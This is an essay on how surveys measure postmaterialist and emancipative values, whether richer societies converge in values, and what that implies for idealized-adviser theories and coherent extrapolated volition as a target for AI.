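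In the critics' own data from Germany in 1997, the odds of being a postmaterialist rather than a materialist were about 15 times as high among people aged 18 to 25 as among those over 65, with a 95% range of roughly 6 to 38. This estimate, by Clarke and colleagues, allows for the version of the question, people's economic worries, education, income, sex and region. The same comparison in Canada shows no clear difference. The German age gap therefore isn't a product of the prices item, but one can't assume that every rich country has such a gap once education and income are held constant.

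### Economic priorities and attitudes to authority

Even with a perfect economic item, the index might combine two separate dimensions of values. The political scientist Scott Flanagan argued this in *Changing Values in Advanced Industrial Societies* (1982) and several other articles, mostly using Japanese surveys. In his account, one dimension is the priority people give to economic goals, and the other runs from authoritarian values, such as discipline and respect for order, to libertarian ones, such as autonomy and free expression.

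On Flanagan's account, economic priorities and attitudes to authority are separate dimensions, but the index measures both on a single scale. For example, a wealthy retired officer may care little about money and a great deal about order, while a young street trader may need every penny and still want the police to leave people alone. Of the index's four goals, only fighting rising prices is economic. The other three concern authority and freedom, so a generation could score as much more postmaterialist because it is less deferential, without giving economic security any lower priority.

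Flanagan also pointed to how quickly the Japanese scores changed. Between 1976 and 1980 the share of materialists fell from 38% to 14%, and the index rose from -36 to -3. The share choosing more say for the people rose from 32% to 70%. Generational replacement can't produce changes this large in four years.

Inglehart replied that Flanagan wasn't measuring priorities. Flanagan asked separately whether people were for or against discipline and frugality, and he inferred their priorities from what they considered the most important problem facing the government. Inglehart regarded the separate authority dimension as distinctively Japanese. He also found that some items in the longer index had changed meaning in translation. When translated back from Japanese, the goal of a less impersonal, more humane society became a society with more harmonious human relations. Someone who dislikes conflict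 and values conformity could easily choose that goal, though Inglehart had intended the item to attract the opposite kind of person.

Later work found signs of more than one dimension outside Japan. Paul Warwick's *Disputed Cause, Disputed Effect* (1998) separated the goals that express support for democracy from the other postmaterialist goals and found that the two were only weakly related. This fits Duch and Taylor's explanation of why education matters so much. It also means that a relationship between security and the index doesn't show whether security reduces the priority of economic goals, weakens deference to authority, or both.

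### Whether the choices are random

Davis and Davenport (1999), in *Assessing the Validity of the Postmaterialism Index*, doubted that individual answers reflect any underlying dimension. Someone who puts maintaining order first has three goals left, of which only fighting rising prices is materialist. If they chose at random, they would pick it second a third of the time, and if they had a materialist outlook, they should pick it more often. Davis and Davenport found that Americans' choices increasingly resembled what chance would produce, and that the index predicted little about people's views on political and social issues. In a telephone survey of 1,009 people in Michigan, the order in which interviewers read out the goals affected which one people put first.

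Inglehart and Abramson replied that this standard of randomness assumes the four goals are equally popular. If nearly everyone chooses order and free speech over the other two, most people will be classed as mixed, even if the few who choose prices are thorough materialists. They also objected that some of the issues Davis and Davenport picked are unrelated to the theory, and maintained that the index predicts views well on issues that are related to it.

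The German data of Clarke and colleagues allow a rough check of whether answers were random. In western Germany in 1996, 41% put order first, 24% more say, 18% prices and 17% free speech. If people had chosen their second goal independently of their first, in proportion to these popularities, about 32% would have been pure materialists or pure postmaterialists. The actual share was 46%. In eastern Germany, the same calculation gives about 29%, and the actual share was also 46%. German answers were therefore noisy but not random, though American answers may still have been close to random.

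Another of Davis and Davenport's results is more troubling for comparisons between rich and poor countries. Among people in seventeen societies who put a postmaterialist goal first, the chance that their second choice was also postmaterialist was highest in the Netherlands and Germany and lowest in Nigeria and South Africa. Some of this difference could reflect how popular the goals are in each country. But Dutch people may also connect free speech with having more say in government in a way that Nigerians don't. If so, a low score in Nigeria doesn't simply mean holding the same value less strongly than the Dutch do.

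Asking people to rank goals affects how the goals seem to be related. If people rank four goals from 1 to 4, the ranks always add up to 10, so a goal can move up only if another moves down. Random rankings would therefore produce a correlation of -1/3 between any two goals. Hino and Imai (2008) report that critics prefer separate ratings for this reason. In *Polarized Priorities or Flexible Alternatives?* (1994), Clive Bean and Elim Papadakis compared the two methods in Australia. With rankings, they found the same pattern as Inglehart. With ratings, people who valued the materialist goals tended to value the postmaterialist ones too, and age was no longer related to postmaterialism.

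Inglehart noted that his dimension reappeared when Bean and Papadakis corrected for some people's habit of rating everything highly. Even so, the Australian result suggests that older people may value free speech as much as younger people do and differ only in what they would give up for it.

### Measurement invariance

A survey scale has measurement invariance if people who hold a value equally strongly give the same answers on average, whichever country or period they live in. Suppose a survey asks people in two countries how justifiable divorce is, from 1 to 10, in order to measure how strongly they support freedom of choice. In each country,

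answer = *a* + *b* × support for freedom of choice

Suppose a survey asks how justifiable divorce is, and each person's answer equals *a* + *b* × their support for freedom of choice. In Country A, *a* = 2 and *b* = 1. In Country B, *b* is also 1, but *a* = 0 because divorced women often lose their homes, so even people who support freedom of choice hesitate to call divorce justifiable. A person with a support of 5 answers 7 in Country A and 5 in Country B. The survey therefore shows a two-point gap between people who value freedom of choice equally.

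If *b* is the same in both countries, as in this example, researchers can still compare how much each country changes, because a one-point rise in support raises the answer by one point in both. If *b* also differs, they can't compare the sizes of changes or correlations either. The same problem arises within one country over time. In Canada and Germany in the 1990s, people worried about their livelihoods were less likely to choose "fighting rising prices" than equally worried people would have been during high inflation, so the item wasn't invariant.

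Researchers usually test for invariance by checking whether the items relate to one another in the same way in each country. *Global attitude measurement* applied such a test to the postmaterialism scale in the World Values Survey. It used a Rasch model, in which a person's answers depend only on their position on a single scale and how easy each item is to endorse. It found that the scale measured more than one thing, and that some items were biased even after the analysis allowed for people's sex and other social characteristics.

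### The dispute over emancipative values

Welzel's emancipative values scale is less sensitive to inflation because none of its twelve items is about prices. The items cover topics ranging from independence in children to abortion and divorce. Three of them come from the postmaterialism questions, so the two scales partly overlap.

José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested the World Values Survey scales in *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey* (2016) and concluded that the scales aren't comparable across countries. They found that the items fitted together as intended mainly in rich democracies. In *The Index of Emancipative Values* (2018), Boris Sokolov concluded that the model behind Welzel's scale was wrong and that its scores can't reliably be compared between countries.

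Welzel and Inglehart first replied to Alemán and Woods in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016). With two colleagues, they gave a fuller answer in *Non-invariance? An Overstated Problem With Misconceived Causes* (2021). They argued that invariance tests can fail for purely arithmetical reasons. Suppose 98% of Swedes accept divorce and 50% approve of some other freedom. Even if everyone who opposes divorce also opposes the other freedom, the correlation between the two answers can't exceed about .14. In a country divided evenly on both questions, it could be as high as 1. In the test, the items would appear to be related differently in the two countries, even if people in both understood them the same way.

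They also argued that the items needn't be closely related. In most tests of invariance, a value is assumed to cause the answers, so the answers should rise and fall together. Welzel and his colleagues treat the scale more like a price index, which adds up the cost of bread, rent and fuel whether or not these rise together. They judge the scale by whether its national averages are related to other things, such as democracy, as theory predicts, and they report that failing the invariance tests doesn't affect these relationships.

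Bart Meuleman and colleagues disagreed in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2023). They pointed out that statistical models for answers on short, closed scales deal with much of the arithmetical problem. They also thought that Welzel and his colleagues hadn't justified treating values like a price index. In a separate comment, Ronald Fischer and colleagues added that a scale can behave as theory predicts and still be biased. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert replied to both groups in *Against the Mainstream* (2023) that the usual tests can't distinguish differences in meaning from differences in averages.

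Welzel and his colleagues are right that a failed test doesn't prove that people understand the questions differently, or show how large any bias is. But their own standard, whether the scale correlates with what the theory predicts, is unsuitable for finding out whether security changes values. Suppose *a* is higher in rich countries for every item, perhaps because people there have learned which answers sound enlightened. The scale would then correlate with national income, as the theory predicts, even if people everywhere had the same values. Researchers who report that correlation as a finding therefore can't also use it to prove that the scale works.

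Researchers could check whether an answer means the same thing in each country by asking people to judge the same imaginary cases, or by interviewing them about what they had in mind when they answered. If Nigerians and Dutch people mean the same thing by "more say in important government decisions", the arithmetical explanation of a failed test becomes much more convincing.

### What depends on the four items

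Estimates of how adults respond to present conditions are the most vulnerable to this problem, because they often rely on year-to-year changes in the four-item index. Tormos's estimates for inflation have this weakness. Without better measures, it is also unclear how much of the index's rise in the 1980s was a change in values.

Differences between generations in the same survey are more reliable, because old and young people answer the same question in the same year. They also appear in the West German survey of 1962 and on the survival versus self-expression dimension. These measures have freedom and tolerance in common, so the evidence that younger generations are more libertarian is better than the evidence that they give economic security lower priority.

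The difference between rich and poor countries also appears on several scales, but the scales overlap. The survival versus self-expression dimension includes the four-item index, which partly explains why the two correlate so strongly. Even considerable bias would probably not erase a contrast as extreme as that between Pakistan and Sweden, but it might change the rankings of countries with similar scores.

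Jan Marcus examined 99 surveys of the German population and found that the share of postmaterialists varied significantly between them, even among people born in the same year and interviewed in the same year. The Eurobarometer differed strongly from the ALLBUS, Germany's general social survey, and results also depended on the polling institute and how it chose its sample. This makes it more likely that the change of survey produced some of the rise that Inglehart reports between 1999 and 2006.

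The American study of job preferences by Cotofan and colleagues avoids most of these problems. It doesn't use the four items or compare countries, and ranking income against meaningful work is closer to the trade-off in the scarcity hypothesis than choosing between order and free speech. Its result is therefore some of the best evidence that material security affects what people put first, at least in a job.

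## Whether richer societies come to share the same values

Rising security could move people everywhere towards freedom and self-expression and still leave them disagreeing. If security leads all societies to the same priorities, an attempt to extrapolate human values to better conditions could start from almost anyone's values and reach much the same result. If societies' values stay as far apart as they are now, or move further apart, the result depends on whose values it starts from. A proposal such as coherent extrapolated volition, which relies on what people would agree on, would then have less agreement to draw on.

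### Convergence, parallel movement and divergence

Imagine two countries, Norland and Sudland, with scores from 0 to 100 for how much priority their people give to freedom over security. Norland starts at 40 and Sudland at 20, and both become more secure at the same pace. Their scores could develop in three ways:

| Model | Norland: start, 20 years, 40 years | Sudland: start, 20 years, 40 years | Gap: start, 20 years, 40 years |
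|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | 40, 60, 70 | 20, 50, 65 | 20, 10, 5 |
| Parallel movement | 40, 50, 60 | 20, 30, 40 | 20, 20, 20 |
| Divergence | 40, 55, 70 | 20, 25, 30 | 20, 30, 40 |

Under convergence, every twenty years each country closes half the remaining distance to a shared endpoint of 80. Under parallel movement, both gain 10 points in that time, so Sudland never catches up. Under divergence, the same rise in security adds 15 points in Norland and only 5 in Sudland.

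Both countries move towards freedom in all three models, so evidence that people around the world have moved in the direction Inglehart predicts can't show which model is right. We can tell the models apart only by the gap between the two countries' values, and only if the countries are about equally secure. If Norland grows rich while Sudland stays poor, their values may move apart even though their people would agree if both countries were rich.

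### Lasting religious and historical differences

In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values* (2000), Inglehart and Wayne Baker compared 65 societies using the first three waves of the World Values Survey. They scored each society on two scales, one running from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression values. Rich societies were generally closer to the secular-rational and self-expression ends than poor ones. But societies with a shared Protestant, Catholic, Orthodox, Islamic, Confucian or communist past also had similar scores, even after Inglehart and Baker allowed for economic development. They concluded that development pushes societies' values in a common direction without making them converge.

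This religious heritage seems to affect whole nations, not just believers. Inglehart and Baker found that Catholics and Protestants in the same country differ much less in their values than countries do. They suggested that schools and mass media pass on a national culture to everyone, including people who never go to church. They also found that many formerly communist societies moved back towards survival values when their economies collapsed in the 1990s, as the scarcity hypothesis predicts.

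Surveys spanning less than twenty years can't easily distinguish parallel movement from slow convergence. If a gap of 20 points halved every sixty years, it would still be about 17 points after fifteen years, and a change in the sample could hide that narrowing. Present wealth also doesn't show how long a society has been rich. Protestant northern Europe industrialised before most of Catholic southern Europe, so its older citizens grew up more secure. Under the formative-years hypothesis, this alone would produce some of the difference that Inglehart and Baker attribute to religion.

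In *Dimensions and Dynamics of National Culture*, Beugelsdijk and Welzel (2018) compared generations using more data, the pooled answers of 495,011 people in 110 countries surveyed between 1981 and 2014. They divided these people into five cohorts born between 1900 and 1999. They used three dimensions rather than Inglehart's two: collectivism to individualism, duty to joy, and distrust to trust. They got these by reducing the six dimensions of Geert Hofstede, who had compared national cultures by surveying IBM employees.

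Younger generations were more individualistic and emphasized joy more, to the extent that economic development had improved their living conditions. Trust showed no clear trend. Beugelsdijk and Welzel had not expected one, because they thought security would increase people's trust in one another but reduce their trust in institutions. They explain the other two trends with much the same reasoning as the scarcity hypothesis, which they think applies to people everywhere.

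Even so, roughly half of the variation between national cultures was unique to each country. Beugelsdijk and Welzel attribute it to lasting differences in starting level dating from the remote past. Suppose countries' scores have a standard deviation of 10, and so a variance of 100. If every country reached the same level of development and the other half of the variance disappeared, the remaining variance of 50 would give a standard deviation of about 7, so the differences between countries would shrink by less than a third.

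That would count against a common endpoint, but some of the lasting half may reflect a lack of measurement invariance, meaning that the same questions don't measure the same thing in every country, rather than a difference in values. Some of the change between generations might also be an effect of age, since 25-year-olds in any generation may care more about enjoying themselves than 70-year-olds do.

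### Growing differences between countries since 1981

Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev measured how much values differ between countries in *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024). They used 40 questions about values that were included in all seven waves of the World Values Survey between 1981 and 2022, with answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries. For each question and wave, they calculated the standard deviation of the countries' average answers. It rose over time for 27 of the 40 questions.

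The seven questions with the strongest trend ask whether homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion are justifiable, and whether obedience is important in a child. From the first wave to the last, the spread between countries grew by 141% for homosexuality, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for obedience. Countries tended to diverge more on questions more closely related to Welzel's emancipative values (a correlation of .54). Jackson and Medvedev found no clear relationship of this kind for secular values.

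Pakistan and Australia are an extreme case of divergence. Between the first and most recent surveys in each country, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in children rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan and fell from 39% to 18% in Australia. More often, values changed in one group of countries and stayed about the same in another. Average support for emancipative values rose in Europe, Oceania and the Americas but hardly changed in Asia and Africa.

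The percentages probably exaggerate the change, because few countries took part at first. One comparison in the study includes 11 countries from the first wave and 52 from the seventh, and a larger and more varied group will usually differ more. Jackson and Medvedev therefore repeated the analysis with 33 countries that took part in the 1990s, the 2000s and the 2010s. These countries' values were further from the global median in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but no further in the 2010s than in the 2000s. The increase between the first two decades shows that new countries joining don't explain all of the divergence.

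Most of the questions with the largest divergence also concern attitudes to particular kinds of conduct. The question about children comes closer to measuring priorities, because respondents can choose at most five qualities from a list. Countries diverged on it too, but much less than on homosexuality.

Countries tended to share values with countries of similar wealth, and wealth was the strongest correlate of similarity in values. Geographical distance became more important over time, with its standardized coefficient rising from 0.16 in the first wave to 0.35 in the seventh, so neighbouring countries were growing more alike while the world as a whole grew less so. Countries with similar religions also had more similar values, even when they were equally rich.

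Jackson and Medvedev suggest that wealth has encouraged emancipative values in the West but not in most other places. One of their tests supports this less than it seems to, because it measures how far a country's values are from the global median but not in which direction. In Europe, richer countries were further from the median, while in Asia and Africa there was no significant relationship. Suppose the median is 40, a poor Asian country scores 25 and a rich one scores 42. Wealth may have added 17 points, yet the rich country is closer to the median. The flat averages for Asia and Africa are better evidence for their view.

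### Divergence or delay

Countries can also move apart for decades on their way to the same endpoint. Suppose every society goes from 20 to 80 in sixty years, at one point a year, once its people become secure. Norland starts in 1950 and Sudland in 1990:

| Year | Norland | Sudland | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 1970 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 1990 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 2010 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
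| 2030 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 2050 | 80 | 80 | 0 |

A researcher who surveyed both countries from 1970 to 2010 would see the gap widen and then level off. Jackson and Medvedev found much the same pattern for the seven questions with the strongest trend. The spread grew until the fifth wave, in the late 2000s, and then changed little. Their results therefore don't rule out convergence later in the century, and they mention that some countries may not have been rich long enough for their values to change.

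Societies that became rich recently but are now as rich as the West offer a better test. Jackson and Medvedev compare Hong Kong with Canada. Both had a GDP per head of about $25,000 in 2000 and about $50,000 in 2020. The average rating of homosexuality as justifiable, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap grew from 0.20 to 0.30.

Delay could explain the gap in 2000, because older people in Hong Kong had grown up much poorer than older Canadians, but it doesn't explain why the gap grew. As people with secure childhoods replaced that generation, opinion in Hong Kong should have changed faster than in Canada. Something other than security must have slowed the change in Hong Kong or sped it up in Canada, where parliament legalised same-sex marriage in 2005.

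The same two societies converged on another question. Between 2000 and 2021, the share of people who chose work ethic as an important quality for children rose from 19% to 52% in Hong Kong and fell from 53% to 47% in Canada, so the gap shrank from 34 points to 5. Equally rich societies can thus move closer on some values and further apart on others, which an average over 40 questions does not show.

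### Trends since 2006

The seventh wave of the World Values Survey closed in April 2024 with late additions from India and Uzbekistan. Together with the European Values Study, it covers more than 156,000 people in 92 countries and regions. In Western Europe, the post-war generations hardly differed in postmaterialism by 2006, so generational replacement could raise it only a little further, but moral attitudes continued to change.

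*Le schisme intérieur* (Algan and Chatain, 2026), a study for the French research centre Cepremap, uses all seven waves to compare Western Europe, North America and Eastern Europe. Acceptance of divorce, homosexuality and gender equality has kept rising in the West, but at different speeds among different groups within each country. In the latest surveys, young women were clearly more liberal than young men, a gap barely visible in the early waves. In North America, whether people place themselves on the left or the right now predicts their moral attitudes better than age does. In Eastern Europe, attitudes to homosexuality, abortion and some family norms became more liberal after communism fell but have since partly moved back.

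The growing importance of politics may not mean that politics changes people's values. Someone who opposes abortion may now call herself right-wing because the parties have taken sides on it more clearly than they had in 1981. The difference between young men and women is harder to reconcile with Inglehart's theory. Brothers and sisters grow up in the same homes with much the same material security, so their parents' income can't explain why they disagree. Other kinds of insecurity might, for example if young men worry more about their status or young women about their rights.

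Algan and Chatain also found that people aged 18 to 34 are more likely than older people to favour a strong leader who can ignore parliament. In Western Europe, this reverses the pattern of the 2000s and 2010s. It doesn't fit the expectation that each secure generation will care more than the last about having a say in government. The same young people are often tolerant about sex and family life, so the self-expression values that rose together in earlier generations may no longer do so.

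### First results from the eighth wave

The eighth wave began in January 2024, and the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey (WVS)* gives 2026 as its planned end. Much of Europe is being surveyed late in that period. According to the European Values Study's *Survey 2026*, the first country in its new round began interviewing in December 2025 and the others follow during 2026. Greece and Peru have already published national results. Until more countries publish theirs, the results can show how values have changed within Greece and Peru but not whether values are converging worldwide.

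Interviewers questioned 1,200 people in Greece in March and April 2025. diaNEOsis, the research organisation behind the survey, published provisional tables in *World Values Survey Wave 8* (2025) and a fuller account in *World Values Survey* (2026). The figures for religion below come from the provisional tables, and some of those for 2017 are approximate because the published account gives only the size of the change.

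| Share of Greeks who | 2017 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Call religion very or fairly important | 82% | 69% |
| Would not want homosexuals as neighbours | about 33% | 19% |
| Think men should have priority when jobs are scarce | about 37% | 27% |
| Think university matters more for a boy | 8% | 16% |
| Favour a strong leader free of parliament and elections | 9% | 18% |
| Favour military government | 6% | 15% |

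Greeks have become less religious and more tolerant of homosexuality, and twice as many now favour a leader whom parliament can't control. A single score for self-expression would average these changes and might show almost no change. Education and region also matter. Among people with higher education, 12% would not want homosexual neighbours, and the figure is 13% in the region around Athens.

Neither country's published summary gives a score on the postmaterialism index, but the Greek answers to one question may limit how many Greeks can be postmaterialists. Asked to choose the country's most important issues, 77% of Greeks named fighting rising prices. The provisional tables list this question under the postmaterialism index. If it uses the standard list of four goals, everyone who chose prices is materialist or mixed, so at most 23% of Greeks can be postmaterialists. Greece had just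 been through several years of high inflation, so the answers may reflect rising prices more than a lasting change in values.

*Cambios y continuidades* (Aragón, Cruz and colleagues, 2026) covers the Peruvian surveys from 1996 to 2025. The latest surveyed 1,600 people between August and October 2025. In *Perú*, a commentary for the polling company Ipsos, Wiener (2026) describes the results as a retreat into conservatism and blames political instability, immigration and overstretched public services. The share of Peruvians who would not want immigrants as neighbours rose from 10% to 33%. The share rose from 7% to 31% for people of another religion and from 5% to 34% for people who speak another language. Over the same period, the share who would not want homosexual neighbours fell from 54% to 30%.

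Peru is considerably richer than it was in 1996, so on income alone one would expect more tolerance of all four groups. Wiener's explanation fits the scarcity hypothesis if Peruvians feel less secure despite their higher incomes, but she offers no separate measure of how secure they feel. The four figures for 2025 are also oddly similar, between 30% and 34%, given that the groups are so different and the figures for 1996 ranged from 5% to 54%. A change in how interviewers asked the question could produce this. If they once showed people a list and asked them to pick out unwelcome neighbours, and now ask about each group in turn, more people would object to groups they had never thought about. Until someone checks this, the rise in intolerance is weaker evidence of a reversal than its size suggests.

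## Proposals to work out what people would want under better conditions

If insecurity explains why many Peruvians reject immigrant neighbours, feeling safer might change some of their answers. Others might answer differently if they knew more about immigrants or had longer to think. Philosophers who ask what people would want under better conditions have mostly imagined them with better knowledge and reasoning. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the best-known proposal of this kind for AI, also includes hypothetical changes in how people grow up, and material security could affect the result through those changes.

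### Ideal advisers

On the simplest account, whatever a person desires is good for her. This fails when she is misinformed, as when she wants a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, traces how philosophers tried to improve on this account, first by considering what she would want with full information. But a fully informed version of a person can be so different from her that its desires don't suit her. In one of Shemmer's examples, a labourer with little schooling has an informed counterpart who has learned to enjoy proving theorems. The counterpart's wish for a hard mathematical problem has little bearing on what would make the labourer's life go well.

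In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton proposed an ideal-adviser theory, in which a person's good is what her fully informed and rational self would want her to want in her actual situation. Suppose Lena is considering a job at a theatre and doesn't know that it is nearly bankrupt. Her fully informed self has no reason to ask about the theatre's finances, because she already knows about them, but she would want Lena to ask.

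Michael Smith gives a similar account of reasons for action in *The Moral Problem* (1994), on which people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational. He also expects fully rational people to agree about what to do in any given circumstances. Railton's theory doesn't need this agreement, because it concerns only what is good for each person.

Philosophers disagree about what makes an adviser ideal. *On the limits of idealized values* lists several possibilities, including full information, a vivid imaginative grasp of the facts, the removal of biases, and the result of argument or negotiation between people with different perspectives. These standards could easily lead to different advice.

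David Enoch asked why anyone who thinks that desires make things good should idealize desires at all. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, discusses Enoch's analogy with a watch. Charging a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be right and there would be nothing to improve. Sobel replies that information gives people a more accurate idea of what they are choosing. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, we might have her cleanse her palate between flavours so that she tastes each one properly. We can do this without assuming a right answer apart from her own taste.

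Sobel's reply justifies correcting Lena's mistake about the theatre, but it doesn't by itself justify giving her a different childhood. Growing up in greater security might help her understand her choices, but it might also change her tastes without teaching her anything.

### Whether one adviser can judge every life

To compare the lives open to a person, an adviser must know what each is like for the person living it. Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), and Connie Rosati, in a 1995 paper, doubted that anyone could. Living one life changes how a person experiences another. Someone who remembers going hungry, for instance, can't experience wealth as someone who has always been rich does. Sobel considered an adviser who lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and remembers them all at the end. But an adviser who remembers every life may be too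 different from the people who lived them to judge those lives properly, and Sobel thought the process might drive the adviser insane.

Rosati also asked why the actual person should care what the adviser wants. In a review of her paper, Norlin (1995) gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. An adviser who fully understood how her friends feel might want her to stop, but if she lacks empathy, the advice may not move her. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are among her motivations. If the woman would like to be kinder, the advice appeals to something she already cares about, but the objection still holds if she wouldn't.

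Shemmer suggests requiring that the adviser be able, in principle, to justify the advice to the actual person or to someone she has good reason to trust. If Lena's adviser had converted to a religion that the facts permit but don't require, the adviser couldn't tell Lena to convert merely because the adviser had. But Shemmer doubts that even this version fits ordinary ideas of well-being.

The best reply to both objections is to require less of the adviser. Norlin points out that the objections apply to an adviser who knows everything about a person's options, but may not apply to one who knows only what that person is capable of knowing. In a 2012 essay on the discussion site LessWrong, the member crazy88 and a co-author argue that an AI needs only a reasonably accurate way of finding out what people value, whereas Railton's theory has to define people's good correctly in every case. They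 suggest simulating many versions of a person that have developed in different ways from different starting times, and letting these versions vote and trade with one another.

With such a parliament, no single mind has to consider every life. But each member may still misjudge lives it hasn't lived, and the result depends on who the members are. If most of them developed in poverty, they may outvote those who developed in security. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes a similar problem with someone who would prefer being single if she married, and would prefer being married if she stayed single. More information needn't resolve this, because neither preference has to rest on a mistake. A secure Lena who puts freedom first and an insecure Lena who puts income first could likewise both be fully informed.

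### Indirect normativity

Yudkowsky (2004) argues in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that designers who tried to list everything a very advanced AI should value would leave things out. Human psychology has hundreds of drives, and an AI that followed ten commandments might keep people from harm at the cost of their liberty. The list could also contain mistakes. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account on the reference site Arbital, gives the example of ancient Greeks who tell a superintelligence to bring about glorious deaths in battle. Modern designers may be just as wrong about something.

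The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the alternative "indirect normativity", in which designers specify a way of finding out what the AI should aim at and leave the AI to work out the answer. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he argues that no moral theory has the support of most philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong, and that an AI with today's convictions built in could prevent further moral progress. He adds that a superintelligence could reason about these questions better than its designers.

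Telling an AI to do what is right isn't enough. A comment on crazy88's essay compares this to telling a chess program to make good moves, which is useless unless the program has a computable definition of winning. Adding facts to a model of how a person decides, or running the model for longer, at least sounds like something a computer could do.

People who disagree about values might still agree on a method. Arbital gives the example of two scientists whose estimates of the electron's mass differ by a factor of a million. Neither would accept an AI with the other's figure built in, but both would accept one that worked out the mass from the evidence. The comparison is imperfect because an electron has a certain mass whatever the scientists believe, and there may be no comparable fact about how much freedom is worth giving up for security. Arbital concedes that people probably don't all have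 the same moral question in mind.

### The steps of CEV

CEV starts from everyone now alive, who together form its extrapolation base. The AI models their minds in as much detail as it needs and predicts how their wishes would change if they knew more. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but he would ask for box B if he knew that box B holds the diamond.

The AI also predicts what people would want if they could think faster and better, and if they were more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred. The AI then doesn't count that wish as part of what he wants. Arbital describes this step as giving people more self-knowledge and self-control, and notes that it raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others. The 2004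 text also includes the condition that people "had grown up farther together", which Arbital omits.

Yudkowsky uses three measures of how far to trust a prediction, though he calls them ad hoc. Spread is uncertainty about what someone would want, as when Lena might just as easily become someone who takes the theatre job as someone who doesn't. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when she would want whichever job she didn't have. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the prediction to her as she is now.

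The AI then compares people's extrapolated wishes and acts only where they agree, so it leaves people alone on matters like pizza toppings. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might block a weak, muddled preference held by 60%. Preventing something takes less agreement than bringing it about, especially when the prediction is distant. Suppose people's far-future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky thinks the AI shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably should stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecake.

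Two days after writing these rules, Yudkowsky decided that the ones about agreement might not belong in the AI's starting instructions, because they could make a flawed procedure too hard to replace. He intended CEV as a first way to ask what humanity wants, and the answer might be to replace CEV with something else. According to Arbital, CEV is too difficult a goal for anyone's first advanced AI.

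### A wish for revenge

Suppose Marek wants to burn down Olga's shop because he thinks she informed on his brother. The AI's predictions might go like this:

| Step | What Marek would want |
|---|---|
| Starting point | To burn down Olga's shop |
| He learns that Piotr was the informer | To burn down Piotr's shop |
| He considers how feuds spread and sees that Piotr's sons would attack his own children | To ruin Piotr secretly |
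| He realises that he has hated Piotr since school, and he doesn't want to act from hatred | To have Piotr admit what he did |

Suppose nearly everyone in the base, once extrapolated, would want protection from revenge attacks, but people would disagree about whether informers should have to confess. The AI could then prevent attacks but would leave the question of confession alone.

If Marek thinks revenge is honourable, he might still want to burn down the shop after every step. The comparison with other people would then protect Piotr if enough of them would oppose the attack, but not if most people's extrapolated wishes favoured burning informers' shops. Yudkowsky accepts that the majority's extrapolated wishes could be terrible. He suggests a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the outcome before the AI acts and can only approve or stop it.

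### What growing up together would involve

Yudkowsky explains the clause about growing up mainly in terms of how people influence one another. An AI that extrapolated each person as if they made decisions alone in a padded cell would miss this influence, including the ways it makes people kinder. To illustrate the whole process, he imagines adding new knowledge to someone's mind, having them think for a year, and finding out what they believe "after growing up for fifty years".

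He doesn't say how rich or safe people would be during those fifty years. A designer would have to decide at least the following:

| Choice | Some options | Guidance in the 2004 text |
|---|---|---|
| Starting age | Each person's present age, or childhood again | The extrapolation starts from the present self |
| Material security | Present incomes, equal incomes, or no need to earn a living | None |
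| Education | Present schools, or the same schooling for everyone | People know more, but how they learn it is open |
| Peers | Neighbours, compatriots, or people from all over the world | People interact, and the AI may ignore some influences |
| Length of time | A year, fifty years, or until people's views settle | One year and fifty years appear as illustrations |

These choices could reverse the result. Suppose a group grew up poor, is still poor, and has a percentage difference index of -20. Suppose also, as in the earlier model of value change, that security at age 15 adds 20 points and present security adds 10. If the AI models these people with more information, and this doesn't affect their priorities, their index stays at -20. If it models them after fifty more years in secure conditions, the index rises to -10. If it also models them as having had a secure childhood, the index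 reaches +10, and postmaterialists outnumber materialists.

The word "farther" suggests that people continue developing from where they are now, and Yudkowsky says elsewhere that extrapolation must begin from a person's current self. On that reading, any lasting effects of growing up poor could remain after the extrapolation.

One reply is that people can choose the conditions themselves, since Yudkowsky wants the AI to extrapolate them as they would wish. If Marek would rather the AI consult a version of him who had never been poor, it could. But Marek would make that choice as someone who grew up poor. He may believe that hardship taught him what matters, while another man with the same childhood believes it warped his judgement. The AI would then extrapolate two similar men under different conditions, and could reach different conclusions about what they want.

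Arbital's version adds knowledge of facts and expected outcomes, consideration of more arguments, and self-knowledge with some additional self-control. It doesn't invent a new upbringing for anyone, so people keep the effects of their actual upbringing except where learning and reflection remove them. The older formula is still in use. LessWrong's entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, last edited in April 2026, includes the clause about growing up together.

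### The order of the steps

The result may also depend on which change comes first. Suppose Marek admires men who avenge insults and wishes he were more like them. If the AI first makes him more like the person he wishes he were, he becomes more vengeful and may dismiss arguments about the harm feuds do as cowardice. If he hears those arguments first, he may stop admiring avengers and wishing to be one.

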